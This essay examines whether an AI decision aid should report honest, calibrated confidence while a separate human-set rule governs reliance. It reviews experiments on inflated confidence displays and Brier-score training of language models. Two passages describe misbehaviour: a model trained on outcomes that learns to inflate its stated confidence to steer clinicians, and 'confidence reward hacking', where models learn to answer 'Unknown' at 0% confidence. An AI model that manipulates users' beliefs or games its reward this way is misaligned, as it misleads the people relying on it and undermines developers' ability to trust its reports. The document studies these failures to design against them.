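# Separating honest AI confidence reports from guidance on when to rely on the AI

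## Two jobs that one confidence number is asked to do

An AI decision aid is software that gives a person an answer, such as a diagnosis or a credit risk, and leaves the final decision to that person. Many aids also report their confidence, which is the model's own estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. Users can learn from this number how likely the answer is to be right, and it can also influence how far they follow the answer. These two purposes sometimes call for different numbers. One proposed remedy is for the model to report its confidence as accurately as it can, and for people to set a separate, openly labelled rule about when to rely on the answer.

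A clinician opens a chest X-ray and sees an AI finding of fluid around the lung, marked 70%. She may want to know how often findings like this one are right. She also has to decide whether to include the finding in her report, reject it or ask a colleague to look. If she handled probabilities perfectly, knowing how often such findings are right would give her most of what she needs to decide. She would combine the 70% with what she knows about the patient and weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a missed illness.

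Real clinicians do not manage this reliably. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI model's probabilities. The model was more accurate than 78% of them. Seeing its probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not improve their diagnoses on average. Their diagnoses improved when the model was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues trace the failure to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own reading, and they treated it as independent evidence although both readings drew on the same image, so they could count the same shadow twice.

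A designer who knows that clinicians give too little weight to a 70% confidence figure may be tempted to show them 85%. There is some evidence that this works. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which people tended to perform better with skewed confidence figures. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) tested non-experts and found that accurate probabilities were not enough to bring their decisions into line with a model's predictions. The researchers also had to correct the displayed scores using prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people distort probabilities when they choose. Participants' stated trust in the model did not depend on which method the researchers used.

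Teaching users can instead favor a number that understates the model's confidence. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged whether images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. Between practice and a final test without AI, they saw the output of a model that was right about 94% of the time. One group saw the model's original probabilities, which understated its accuracy; another saw corrected probabilities; a third saw only the predicted category. Only the first group learned to state probabilities that better matched its own success rate. Its members improved by becoming less certain overall, with no sign that they had learned which cells were hard, and the test took place in the same session. Still, the overcautious probabilities taught users better than the corrected ones, and a number chosen to win compliance might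 differ from both. The paper concludes that the calibrated probability and the signal meant to help the user are "distinct design objects".

### Calibration, reliance, team accuracy and belief management

A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. Suppose the clinician collects ten findings that the model marked 70%. If the model is calibrated, about seven of them are correct, as are about nine of every ten it marked 90%. Even a perfectly calibrated model would get exactly seven right in only about 27% of batches of ten findings marked 70%, assuming the cases are independent, so one afternoon's findings are too few to check calibration. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (Höltgen, 2026) also points out that calibration lets you predict how many events will occur but not which ones, so the clinician can't use the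 70% figure to identify the mistakes.

A calibrated model can also be useless. A model that is right on 70 of every 100 findings and prints 70% beside all of them is perfectly calibrated, but the clinician learns nothing from it about her particular patient. The formal definition that Nalisnick and colleagues use allows for this. They sort cases into groups and call a predictor calibrated, relative to that sorting, if the probability it gives each case equals the average for the case's group. If all cases are in one group, the predictor gives every case the overall rate, or base rate. Finer groups make the probability more specific to the individual case.

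A second model is also right on 70 of 100 findings, but it marks 50 of them at 90% and 50 at 50%. It is calibrated too, with 45 correct in the first group and 25 in the second. If a hospital requires a second reading for anything below 80%, a colleague must read all 100 of the first model's findings but only 50 of the second's, and those 50 contain 25 of the second model's 30 errors. A rule about when to rely on a model can't distinguish between findings if the report it uses gives them the same confidence.

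Because calibration depends on the grouping, two calibrated reports may disagree about the same patient. Höltgen discusses the case of the actress Angelina Jolie, whose doctors told her that she had an 87% risk of breast cancer, presumably from data on women with a particular genetic mutation. Doctors who sorted patients by other features could have reached another figure. Calibration is a property of a set of predictions, and it earns its keep over a set of decisions. Let *p* be the probability reported for a case, let *y* be 1 if the finding proves correct and 0 if it does not, and let *u*(1) and *u*(0) be the value of those two outcomes to the hospital. Höltgen proves that, under a suitable calibration condition, summing over all cases gives

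Σ [*y* · *u*(1) + (1 − *y*) · *u*(0)] = Σ [*p* · *u*(1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(0)]

The left side is what the hospital will actually get, and the right side is what it can calculate in advance. For this to hold, the predictions must be calibrated within each set of cases that carry the same stakes. A model might be calibrated across all X-rays but overconfident about tumours and underconfident about old fractures. Its overall record would look fine, but the hospital's forecast would be wrong for the cases the hospital cares about most.

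Reliance is whether the user adopts the AI's answer, adjusts towards it or ignores it. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) uses the word more narrowly, for arrangements in which the final answer is either the person's own or the AI's. It counts reliance as appropriate when a person who was wrong follows an AI that was right, or when a person who was right disregards bad advice. This standard can only be applied in hindsight, because it requires knowing the correct answer.

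Team accuracy is the share of final decisions that are correct after the person and the AI have both contributed. It can improve without reaching complementarity, where the team outperforms both the person alone and the AI alone. If a clinician alone is right in 80 of 100 cases, the AI alone in 88, and the two together in 84, the AI has improved the clinician's accuracy, but the hospital would have had more correct decisions by using the AI's answers alone.

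Belief management means choosing what to report for its effect on what people believe or do, rather than for its accuracy. It can arise without anyone planning to deceive. Suppose a developer rewards a model for correct final decisions. On one kind of finding, the model is right seven times in ten, and clinicians working alone are right six times in ten. They follow the model when it displays 90% confidence and use their own judgment when it displays 70%. Displaying 90% therefore produces one more correct decision in every ten, so training will push the model to display 90% on findings it gets right only 70% of the time.

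Patients do better in that example, so the practice deserves a serious answer. But the developer has built a system that gets better results by influencing people than by informing them, and the clinician can now use the figure only to do what it suggests. If she wants to combine the AI's reading with an earlier scan she has seen, she starts from a wrong number.

### One finding, two lines on the screen

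In a separated system, the clinician would see the same finding with two lines of text. The first is the confidence report, "Probability that this finding is correct: 70%". The second is a rule, "Department rule: get a second reading below 80%. Set by the radiology quality committee." The rule belongs to the reliance layer, the human-controlled part of the system that recommends an action, sets a threshold or routes cases. A threshold is the confidence level at which the recommended action changes, here 80%. A reliance layer can also include a deferral rule, which determines which cases the AI answers and which go to a person.

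The developers are responsible for the upper line, which is judged only on its accuracy. The committee is responsible for the lower line and may consider anything that bears on the decision, including the harm of a missed diagnosis, the number of colleagues on shift, and radiologists' known habit of underweighting the AI. If the committee lowers the threshold to 65%, this finding no longer needs a second reading, but its probability stays at 70%. If the committee wants more second readings, it must raise the threshold, a change the staff can see, rather than reducing the model's figure to 60%.

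Separation also helps people find out what went wrong. If findings marked 70% prove correct only 55% of the time, the report is faulty and the developers must fix it. If they prove correct 70% of the time but patients still come to harm from findings that didn't get a second reading, the committee has set the threshold for a second reading badly. When a single figure is adjusted to produce the right behaviour, people can't tell what went wrong, because a gap between the figure and the success rate might be an error or the intended adjustment.

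People, like software, can keep the two jobs separate. Agarwal and colleagues asked the radiologists in their study for a probability on a slider and, separately, for a decision about treatment or follow-up. Two radiologists could agree that a finding was 70% likely but disagree about the follow-up because one of them minded false alarms more.

### An older argument about who decides

Philosophers of science argued over the same division in the 1950s. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, started from the fact that scientists accept and reject hypotheses. Evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, and how strong it must be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand high confidence that a drug does not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient, and less that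 a batch of belt buckles is free of defects. Rudner wondered how high a probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before accepting that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. On this view, judging how bad a mistake would be is part of the science. When an AI aid prints "fluid present" with no number, someone has already made the kind of decision Rudner described by choosing how strong the evidence must be for the aid to print it.

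Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves values but drew the opposite lesson, that scientists should stop accepting hypotheses. His example was a batch of polio vaccine. A scientist testing whether the batch is free of active virus cannot tell from that hypothesis whether a physician will give it to children or a veterinarian will give it to pet monkeys. A probability high enough for the monkeys may be too low for the children, so a single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis cannot suit both uses. Adopting the strictest standard does not help, because it is too strict for every less demanding use. Jeffrey argued that the scientist can either give the physician and the veterinarian the same probability and let each decide by the stakes, or make a separate decision for each use. The two-layer design combines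 these options by giving everyone the same probability and adding a rule for each setting.

Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that to report that the probability is *p* is to accept the hypothesis that it is *p*, so the scientist still makes a value judgement, only at an earlier step. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses of that kind either. He acknowledged that his position presupposed a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to apply, and looked nothing like ordinary science, and he ranked Rudner's objection among the weightiest difficulties it faced. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, grants that critics were right to fault Rudner's argument but defends a strengthened version of his conclusion for scientists who advise governments.

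Rudner's point applies in practice to the X-ray case, because someone must decide what "correct" means before anyone can say that a finding is 70% likely to be correct. Agarwal and colleagues had no definitive test for most chest conditions, so they averaged the probabilities given by five specialists and counted a condition as present when the average exceeded one half. Measured against that standard, 70% means a 70% chance of agreeing with the panel. Choosing such a standard involves values, and separating the layers does not remove those values from the report. It does keep out the consequences of error in a particular use, which were Jeffrey's concern, and anyone can score the report once the standard is public. That seems enough for the design to make sense.

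Jeffrey's scheme also had scientists supplying probabilities to "rational agents", and the radiologists show how far trained professionals can fall short of that, which is why a rule is needed at all. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, draws the distinction in its modern form. A prediction estimates what will happen, and a recommendation comes from "a normative mapping from predictions to actions". Many recommendations can fit the same prediction. McKay (2025), in *Who decides?*, describes a lender whose software predicts the risk of default. The firm may recommend refusing applicants on one side of a cut-off, while an employee makes the final decision. A more cautious lender could use the same predictions with a different cut-off.

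Albright places decision systems on a scale with four steps: people decide with no algorithm, people see predictions, people see predictions and recommendations, or fixed rules decide. The two middle steps differ in practice, though discussions of "the algorithm" tend to treat them as one. When Kentucky began to recommend lenient bail based on risk predictions that already existed, judges' decisions changed. An openly labelled rule therefore has its own influence on decisions, and a committee that writes one is steering people, just as a designer who inflates a confidence number is.

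The case for separation depends on two questions. The first is whether an honest confidence report, paired with a visible rule for when to rely on the AI, can improve team accuracy as much as advocates of inflated confidence claim inflation does. The second is whether removing persuasion from the report also removes the reward for managing people's beliefs, or whether that reward reappears wherever someone tunes the rule.

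## What inflated confidence gains, and the result to match

The main experimental case for inflating an AI's confidence comes from *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022). They tested whether people make better final decisions when an AI aid appears more confident than it should be. They used four tasks, each with 32 two-choice questions. Participants identified the period of a painting (Art), the US city in a photograph (Cities), whether a Reddit comment was sarcastic (Sarcasm), or a person's income level from census details (Census).

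Participants answered by moving a pointer along a scale, with one answer at each end and "uncertain" in the middle. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence as a marker on the same scale and could move their pointer again. Confidence in a right answer raised their pay and confidence in a wrong one lowered it, but nobody learned during the experiment which answers were right. The "AI" was the average response of earlier participants who had worked without help, so its advice was roughly calibrated and generally less confident on harder questions.

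### How the researchers inflated the figure

Vodrahalli and colleagues first showed 246 people the advice at close to its original confidence. People changed their response only about half the time, so the researchers modelled users in two stages. One small neural network estimates how likely a person is to react to the advice, and a second estimates how much a person who reacts will change their response. Both use the person's first response, the advice, and personal details such as age and education.

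The researchers then searched for the displayed confidence that would bring these simulated users closest to the right answers. Let *c* be the AI's confidence in the answer it favours, and let *A* = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)), the logarithm of the odds. The displayed confidence in that answer is

*g*(*A*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α*A* + β))

Setting α to 1 and β to 0 leaves the AI's confidence figure unchanged. A larger β raises the whole displayed range, including the lowest figure a user can see, and α controls how steeply the displayed confidence rises with the AI's own. Neither parameter changes the AI's answer.

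Suppose α = 1, β = 1 and the calibrated confidence is 70%. The odds are 0.70 / 0.30, or about 2.33, and their logarithm is 0.85. Adding 1 gives 1.85, which converts back to a displayed confidence of 86%. This display is inflated, meaning it is deliberately set above the calibrated figure to make users follow the AI more. A user who follows the AI only above 80% would have ignored this advice at 70%, but now takes it. The inflated display has lowered her threshold, measured in calibrated confidence, from 80% to about 60% without her being told.

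As with the clinicians in the earlier example, this helps a user who alone is right on 60 of 100 such cases, but a user who is right on 80 makes ten fewer correct decisions as a result. Vodrahalli and colleagues fitted one α and one β for everybody, so both kinds of user would see 86%.

### The measured gains

The researchers recruited 50 new US participants for each task and randomly showed each person either the AI's original confidence or the inflated version. Accuracy improved more with inflated confidence on nearly all the tasks, especially on Art and Cities, where the AI was most accurate. They then tested the same transformation, without refitting it, on 50 people per task in the UK. Final accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher with inflation on Art and 1.7 points higher on Cities, or 5.2 points over the two tasks together. With US and UK participants pooled, the difference in accuracy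 was statistically significant (*p* = 0.009).

The separate figures are rough because only about 25 people saw each display in each task. A further Art test divided 100 US participants into four groups, whose accuracy already ranged from 63.2% to 70.3% before anyone saw advice. The UK figures compare final accuracy, so a difference in initial skill could account for some of the 8.5 points.

That Art test also included a display with the same high confidence for every answer. People who saw it finished at 81.5%, compared with 82.7% for the inflated display and 79.2% for the original. A constant figure can't help anyone tell good advice from bad, so it amounts to a general recommendation to follow the AI. If most of the gain comes from that recommendation, a designer could state it in words and leave the confidence report unchanged. The groups were too small to establish this, but the result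 is encouraging for separating guidance from confidence reports.

Vodrahalli and colleagues wanted to show that designers should account for how people respond to advice. They did not propose inflated confidence as a product feature. They acknowledged that in their experiments "the AI can mislead the user", and they described the methods as "not currently suitable for practical use".

Nizri and colleagues ran the closest later test, using a prospect-theory correction that also changes the displayed figure. Their formula displays a calibrated 70% as about 85%, almost the same as in the worked example above. They asked people how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity given a forecast of rain, or to approve a loan given a forecast of repayment. With the correction, these decisions correlated more strongly with the forecasts, which shows that the forecasts influenced users more but not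 that more of their decisions were right.

### An AI that was better than its users

The AI was more accurate than unaided people on every task Vodrahalli and colleagues used. The table gives people's accuracy in the first round of data collection, before any inflation, alongside the AI's.

| Task | People alone | People after advice | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 63.7% | 75.5% | 90.1% |
| Cities | 70.7% | 77.1% | 87.5% |
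| Sarcasm | 72.7% | 76.1% | 78.1% |
| Census | 70.1% | 73.6% | 78.1% |

On these figures, a participant who copied the AI every time would have beaten the average participant who weighed its advice. But the last column may overstate the quality of the advice people saw on Art and Cities, because the researchers added a little random noise to it in this round and told participants that it was about 80% accurate. The further Art test followed the design of the main experiments, which had no added noise, and people with the inflated display still reached only 82.7%, about seven points below the AI alone.

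When an AI is this much better than people, almost anything that makes them follow it more will help. If people's mistakes on Art were unrelated to the AI's, only the AI would be right in about 33 of every 100 answers, and only the person in about 6. A person who switched to the AI's answer at random would gain about five correct answers for each one lost. On Cities the AI was wrong on only 4 of the 32 questions, so there were few questions on which inflation could do harm. The researchers' simulations fit this account, predicting that inflation would add 3.1 points with an AI that was right 85% of the time, but only 0.7 points with one that was right 75% of the time.

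Always taking the advice is a useful benchmark, but it leaves out most of the reasons for having a person there. The person may know something the AI does not, as when a clinician remembers an earlier scan, or may notice that the AI has started to fail on a new kind of case. Some mistakes are also worse than others, and a count of correct answers doesn't reflect that. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not instruct anyone to follow the advice every time, so we don't know how many would have complied. The benchmark does show that inflation recovered part of the accuracy people were losing by overruling an AI that was more accurate than they were.

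### When the AI is only slightly better, or no better

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested people with an AI much closer to them in accuracy. Participants decided whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right on 65.1% of the photographs and the AI on 70%. The researchers assigned 126 people to three groups of 42. The AI was equally accurate for every group, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. After ten practice photographs, each person judged 30 more, again without learning which answers were right.

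People's accuracy rose by 11.9 points between their first and final answers with the matching 70% display, but by only 7.2 points with the overconfident display and 6.5 with the underconfident one. The overconfident display led people to switch to the AI's answer more often, but on the researchers' measure, switches to wrong answers rose from 28% to 41%.

Copying the AI every time would have gained about five points, less than half of what people gained with the matching display. If that group started near the 65.1% average, it finished at about 77%, better than the AI or people alone. People improved on the AI's accuracy by choosing when to follow it, and the inflated figure made them choose worse. However, Li and colleagues matched only the average confidence to the AI's accuracy and let the figures for individual photographs vary around that average, which does not ensure calibration at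 each confidence level.

In a second experiment, another 126 people were told at the outset whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and they saw the right answers during practice. About 74% of those with the overconfident AI recognised its overconfidence, up from 26% without the warning. They accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, because they had lost trust in the AI's predictions as well as in its confidence figures. They gained 8.0 points, not significantly different from the 7.2 points without the warning, while those with the well-calibrated AI gained 12.5. Designers therefore can't count on disclosure to make up for inflated confidence figures.

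Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) present their results in *Too Sure for Our Own Good* as a direct caution against deliberately inflating an AI's confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. They scripted a simulated AI that got ten of the puzzles right, while people in a pilot study had got about 26% right. Each piece of the AI's advice carried a high, medium or low confidence label. Participants' accuracy rose by 20 points on the puzzles with "calibrated" labels and by 2 points on those with "miscalibrated" ones.

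This gap is weaker evidence about inflation than it seems. Fregosi and colleagues called a label calibrated if it gave high confidence to a right answer or low confidence to a wrong one, and miscalibrated if it did the reverse. Their miscalibrated labels therefore pointed people towards wrong answers and away from right ones. By contrast, the transformation *g* raises the confidence figures but keeps them in order, so advice with a higher true confidence still looks stronger. Ordinary calibration also allows some confident answers to be wrong. The two sets contained different puzzles, which everyone saw in the same order, and differences between the puzzles may have contributed to the gap.

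People were more likely to accept a wrong answer when its confidence label was high, and much more likely to reject a right answer when its label was low. Raising the displayed confidence should therefore lead people to accept more answers, both right and wrong. This helped overall on Art, where the AI was nearly always right, but hurt overall when the AI and the person were about equally accurate.

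Even an unaltered confidence display can increase reliance without improving decisions. In *How Displaying AI Confidence Affects Reliance and Hybrid Human-AI Performance*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers had 135 people classify distorted images with help from an AI that was less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its confidence as shades of green. Showing confidence raised the odds of a correct final decision by 14% with the most accurate AI and lowered them by 23% with the least accurate one. With the AI that was about as accurate as people, the odds that people would switch answers rose by 41%, but there was no significant effect on accuracy. The least accurate AI also had the worst calibration, so the researchers could not separate the effects of low accuracy and misleading confidence.

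Not all the evidence shows that calibration matters to users. Nalisnick and colleagues describe an experiment by Cao and colleagues in which people benefited from confidence scores whether or not the scores were calibrated. They suggest this may be because a score can be calibrated on the AI's information and still fit poorly with what the user knows.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2025), in *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making*, tested this idea with 703 people and a card game. Players saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. They then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change their guess. The researchers estimated that the AI's information was worth only about 13 cards, less than the player's 21. The AI's probabilities were calibrated by design, but they helped less when the player's own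 confidence was a poor guide to what the AI had missed.

The researchers then recalculated the probabilities to be accurate within groups of players with similar confidence, a method called multicalibration. Players made the best available guess about two percentage points more often, although the evidence was strong only where their first guess had already been the best one. The gain is small, and users have to state their confidence before the system shows its own. But the gain comes from making the report more informative, and users can still take the figure at face value.

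### Users who learn to discount the figure

Vodrahalli and colleagues treated their users as unchanging, which they listed as a limitation. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) show that users can adapt to inflated confidence. They asked 200 people to judge over 50 trials whether an AI was right, using only its stated confidence, and told them the correct answer each time. One group saw confidence raised by 1 on the log-odds scale, the same shift as in the worked example. This group accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials and 19% in the last ten, while the group's overall accuracy rose from 55% to 87%.

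Li and Steyvers describe this learning with an equation of the same form as the one that inflates the figure:

ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* · ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Here *c* is now the displayed confidence, *v* is how likely the user thinks the AI is to be right, *b* is her baseline trust and *w* is her sensitivity to the figure. A user who settles on *b* = −1 and *w* = 1 again treats a displayed 86% as a 70% chance that the AI is right. The designer has then lost the extra reliance and would have to inflate the figure further to regain it. Real users may adjust more slowly than these participants, because few workplaces provide the right answer immediately after every decision and because the participants had no useful knowledge of their own to draw on.

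Inflation can also change how confident users are in their own judgment. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own decisions moved towards the AI's stated confidence, and could stay there after the AI was gone. Immediate feedback on correctness weakened the effect. An inflated display might therefore make users too sure of their own judgment, even when they have no AI to consult.

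### The target for a separated system

The gain to match is the improvement from showing inflated confidence instead of calibrated confidence with no recommendation. In the UK experiments, that gain was 5.2 points of final accuracy over the two tasks. Outperforming people who work alone would be too easy a test, since ordinary advice had already raised accuracy on Art from 63.7% to 75.5%. The 5.2 points apply to members of the public who get no feedback and whose AI is clearly better than they are. For such users, the reliance layer could show the calibrated 70% next to a rule to follow the AI above 60%, although a committee would also weigh how harmful each kind of error is. If users obeyed the rule, they would act on the same advice as the user in the worked example. A separate experiment would have to test whether people follow a written rule as readily as they respond to a larger number.

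For users who are nearly as good as the AI, guidance should preserve the 11.9-point gain that Li and colleagues measured with the matching display. Inflated confidence cut that gain to 7.2 points, and a rule telling people to follow the AI on every case could do similar harm. To avoid that, the rule would have to identify the cases where the AI is more likely than the user to be right.

There is no equivalent figure for experts, because none of these experiments showed deliberately inflated confidence to professionals working in their own field. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues gave the AI too little weight, but inflating its confidence would also make it look more reliable in the uncertain cases where it had already worsened their diagnoses.

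## Training and checking a confidence report that is rewarded only for accuracy

The usefulness of a rule to follow the AI when its confidence is above 60% depends on how accurate the reported confidence is. If the model reports 70% confidence in answers that are right half the time, users who follow the rule will also rely on the wrong answers. Developers therefore need to train the model so that an accurate number earns the highest reward, whatever users do with it.

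Proper scoring rules make this possible. A scoring rule is proper if the true probability earns the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which dates from a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. Let *q* be the reported confidence, and let *y* be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is (*q* − *y*)², so confident mistakes cost the most. If the true probability of a right answer is *p*, then

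Expected penalty = *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*²

= (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The report *q* does not affect *p*(1 − *p*), and (*q* − *p*)² is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the best report is the true probability *p*.

Suppose a model marks 100 X-ray findings, each with a 0.7 probability of being right. If it reports 70% confidence, the penalty is 0.09 for each of the 70 right findings and 0.49 for each of the 30 wrong ones, an average of 0.21. If it reports 90%, the penalty is 0.01 for each right finding and 0.81 for each wrong one, an average of 0.25. Exaggerating raises the average penalty by 0.04, the square of the gap between 0.9 and 0.7.

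Some reasonable-looking penalties don't have this property. Suppose the developers used the plain distance between *q* and *y* as the penalty. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.42 for a report of 70% and only 0.30 for a report of 100%. Training would then push the model to report 100% on every answer that was more likely right than wrong.

The Brier score depends only on the model's reported confidence and the correct answer, not on the clinician's decision. The model therefore can't increase its expected reward by reporting 90% confidence in a finding it considers 70% likely, as it could when the developer rewarded correct final decisions. Adding a reward for reliance to the score removes this guarantee.

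### Adding the score to a model's training

Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The reward is usually 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer, and the model's stated confidence doesn't affect the score.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract the Brier penalty from this reward:

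*R* = *y* − (*q* − *y*)²

A right answer at full confidence earns 1, a wrong answer at full confidence earns −1, and any answer at zero confidence earns 0. The penalty gives the model no reason to avoid hard questions, because a model that reports its confidence honestly can expect to earn *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*², where *p* is the chance that its answer is right. An answer with a 70% chance of being right earns 0.49 on average and one with a 40% chance earns 0.16, so the model always does best by giving its most probable answer.

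The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. To create real uncertainty, the researchers removed some of the necessary paragraphs. The model wrote its reasoning, its answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and then a confidence figure.

To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence, calculated the gap between average confidence and success rate in each group, and averaged the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. An error of 0.10 means confidence was off by about ten percentage points. They also measured ranking, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A ranking score of 0.50 is no better than chance.

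| Method | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Ranking, HotpotQA | Calibration error, unfamiliar tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model before this training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| The same, plus a separate confidence classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Reinforcement learning with the Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

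The penalty lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and nearly eliminated the calibration error. After ordinary training, the model gave almost all its answers a confidence between 90% and 100%, but with the penalty it used the whole range. Asking the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a figure reduced its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

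The unfamiliar tasks were six other sets of questions, including trivia, mathematics and graduate-level science. On these, the error averaged 0.21 even with the penalty, which is larger than the deliberate exaggeration from 70% to 86% in the earlier example. An incentive to report honestly during training does not make the reported confidence accurate on questions unlike those in training.

The result also varies between models. When Damani and colleagues repeated the HotpotQA training with OLMo-2-7B, calibration error fell from 0.38 to 0.09, but with Qwen3-8B it fell only from 0.36 to 0.23. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, retested the method on mathematics and found a larger loss of accuracy. Compared with ordinary training, accuracy was about two points lower with Qwen2.5-7B and more than seven points lower with a version of Llama-8B (52.1% instead of 59.5%). Calibration error on unfamiliar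 tasks was between 0.20 and 0.28 across their three models. The *p*² result describes what the best possible model would do under the reward, and training may stop well short of that. All these models are small by current standards, so the figures may not hold for the largest systems.

Lee and Lee propose a remedy in which the model also states a confidence *r* in its reasoning. The reward then loses an extra λ(*q* − *r*)² when the answer is right and μ*r*² when it is wrong, where developers choose the weights λ and μ. In their tests, this reduced calibration error on unfamiliar tasks to 0.16–0.19 and recovered much of the lost accuracy.

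But it also changes which report is best. A low *r* limits the loss when the answer is wrong, and *q* must then also be lower to limit the loss when the answer is right. If both weights are 1, the report that minimises the total expected penalty is about 58% for an answer whose true probability is 70%. Some of the improvement may therefore come from understatement that happens to offset overconfidence. A model that was not overconfident would report too little confidence, and the developers could no longer say that they had rewarded it only for accuracy.

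### When a wrong answer earns more

A calibration reward can backfire if the model can control how hard its own task is. If developers use the Brier penalty alone, an honest report on an answer with a 70% chance of being correct receives an average penalty of 0.21, while gibberish reported with 0% confidence receives none. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero, but its calibration error was also zero because it always reported zero confidence.

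Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, call this confidence reward hacking. It doesn't require a model that plans to fail, since training strengthens whatever earns more. They worked out which rewards rule it out. Let *f*(*c*) be the reward for a right answer with confidence *c*, and *g*(*c*) the reward for a wrong one. A reward removes the incentive to hack if it meets three conditions:

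- The ratios *f*′(*c*)/(*c* − 1) and *g*′(*c*)/*c* are equal at every confidence level, where the primes denote slopes. At the true probability, a small change in the report then gains nothing.
- That shared ratio is never positive. Raising confidence then never reduces the reward for a right answer or increases the reward for a wrong one. If the ratio is always negative, the true probability is the only best report.
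- As confidence approaches zero, a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one.

The last condition protects accuracy. For an honest model, the expected reward rises with the chance of being right at a rate of *f*(*c*) − *g*(*c*). If wrong answers earn more than right ones at low confidence, an unsure model raises its expected reward by becoming even less likely to be right.

The reward used by Damani and colleagues meets the conditions. Its shared ratio is −2 at every confidence level, and right and wrong answers both earn 0 at zero confidence. Doubling the Brier penalty violates the last condition, because a right answer at zero confidence then earns −1 while a wrong one still earns 0. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, an honest report now earns *p*(2*p* − 1) on average, which is negative whenever *p* is between zero and one half. An answer with a 40% chance of being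 right earns −0.08 on average, so the model does better by writing "Unknown" and reporting 0%, which earns 0. If the developers replace the Brier penalty with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, writing "Unknown" earns more whenever the chance of being right is below about 65%.

Tan and colleagues tested these predictions on three small models. The table shows the accuracy of Qwen 2.5 (3B) on a version of HotpotQA in which some questions lacked paragraphs the model needed.

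| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Right answers with the Brier penalty | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Right answers with twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Right answers with the logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |

Doubling the penalty reduced the number of correct answers by more than half on hard questions and by about a sixth on easy ones. In one batch near the end of training, the model tried the same question eight times. It declined to answer six times, reporting 0% confidence, and answered "Hog" twice, with 60% and 70% confidence.

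Hackable rewards did not always do much damage. The doubled penalty lowered accuracy by less than half a point at any difficulty on one mathematics set, but reduced it to almost zero on another. Rewards that meet the conditions remove the incentive to fail, but the model can still learn badly under them. One such reward, a hybrid of the two penalties, reduced accuracy on the easy questions of the second set from 53% to 33%.

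A hospital would sometimes want the model to answer "Unknown". In these runs, a weight in the training formula determined when the model did so, and nobody had chosen that weight with patients in mind. In a separated system, the model would give its best answer with an honest confidence of, say, 40%, and the reliance layer would withhold the answer if that confidence fell below a threshold based on the harm a wrong answer could do.

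Developers can also push confidence reports up or down while keeping honesty as the best strategy. Tan and colleagues built a family of proper rewards that differ in how severely they penalize overconfidence compared with underconfidence. The Brier penalty treats the two equally. In principle, every strictly proper reward in the family leads to the same honest report, but training is imperfect, and models trained with rewards that penalized overconfidence less tended to be more overconfident. An auditor should therefore ask which scoring rule the developers used, as well as whether it was proper.

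### Rewards that run through a listener

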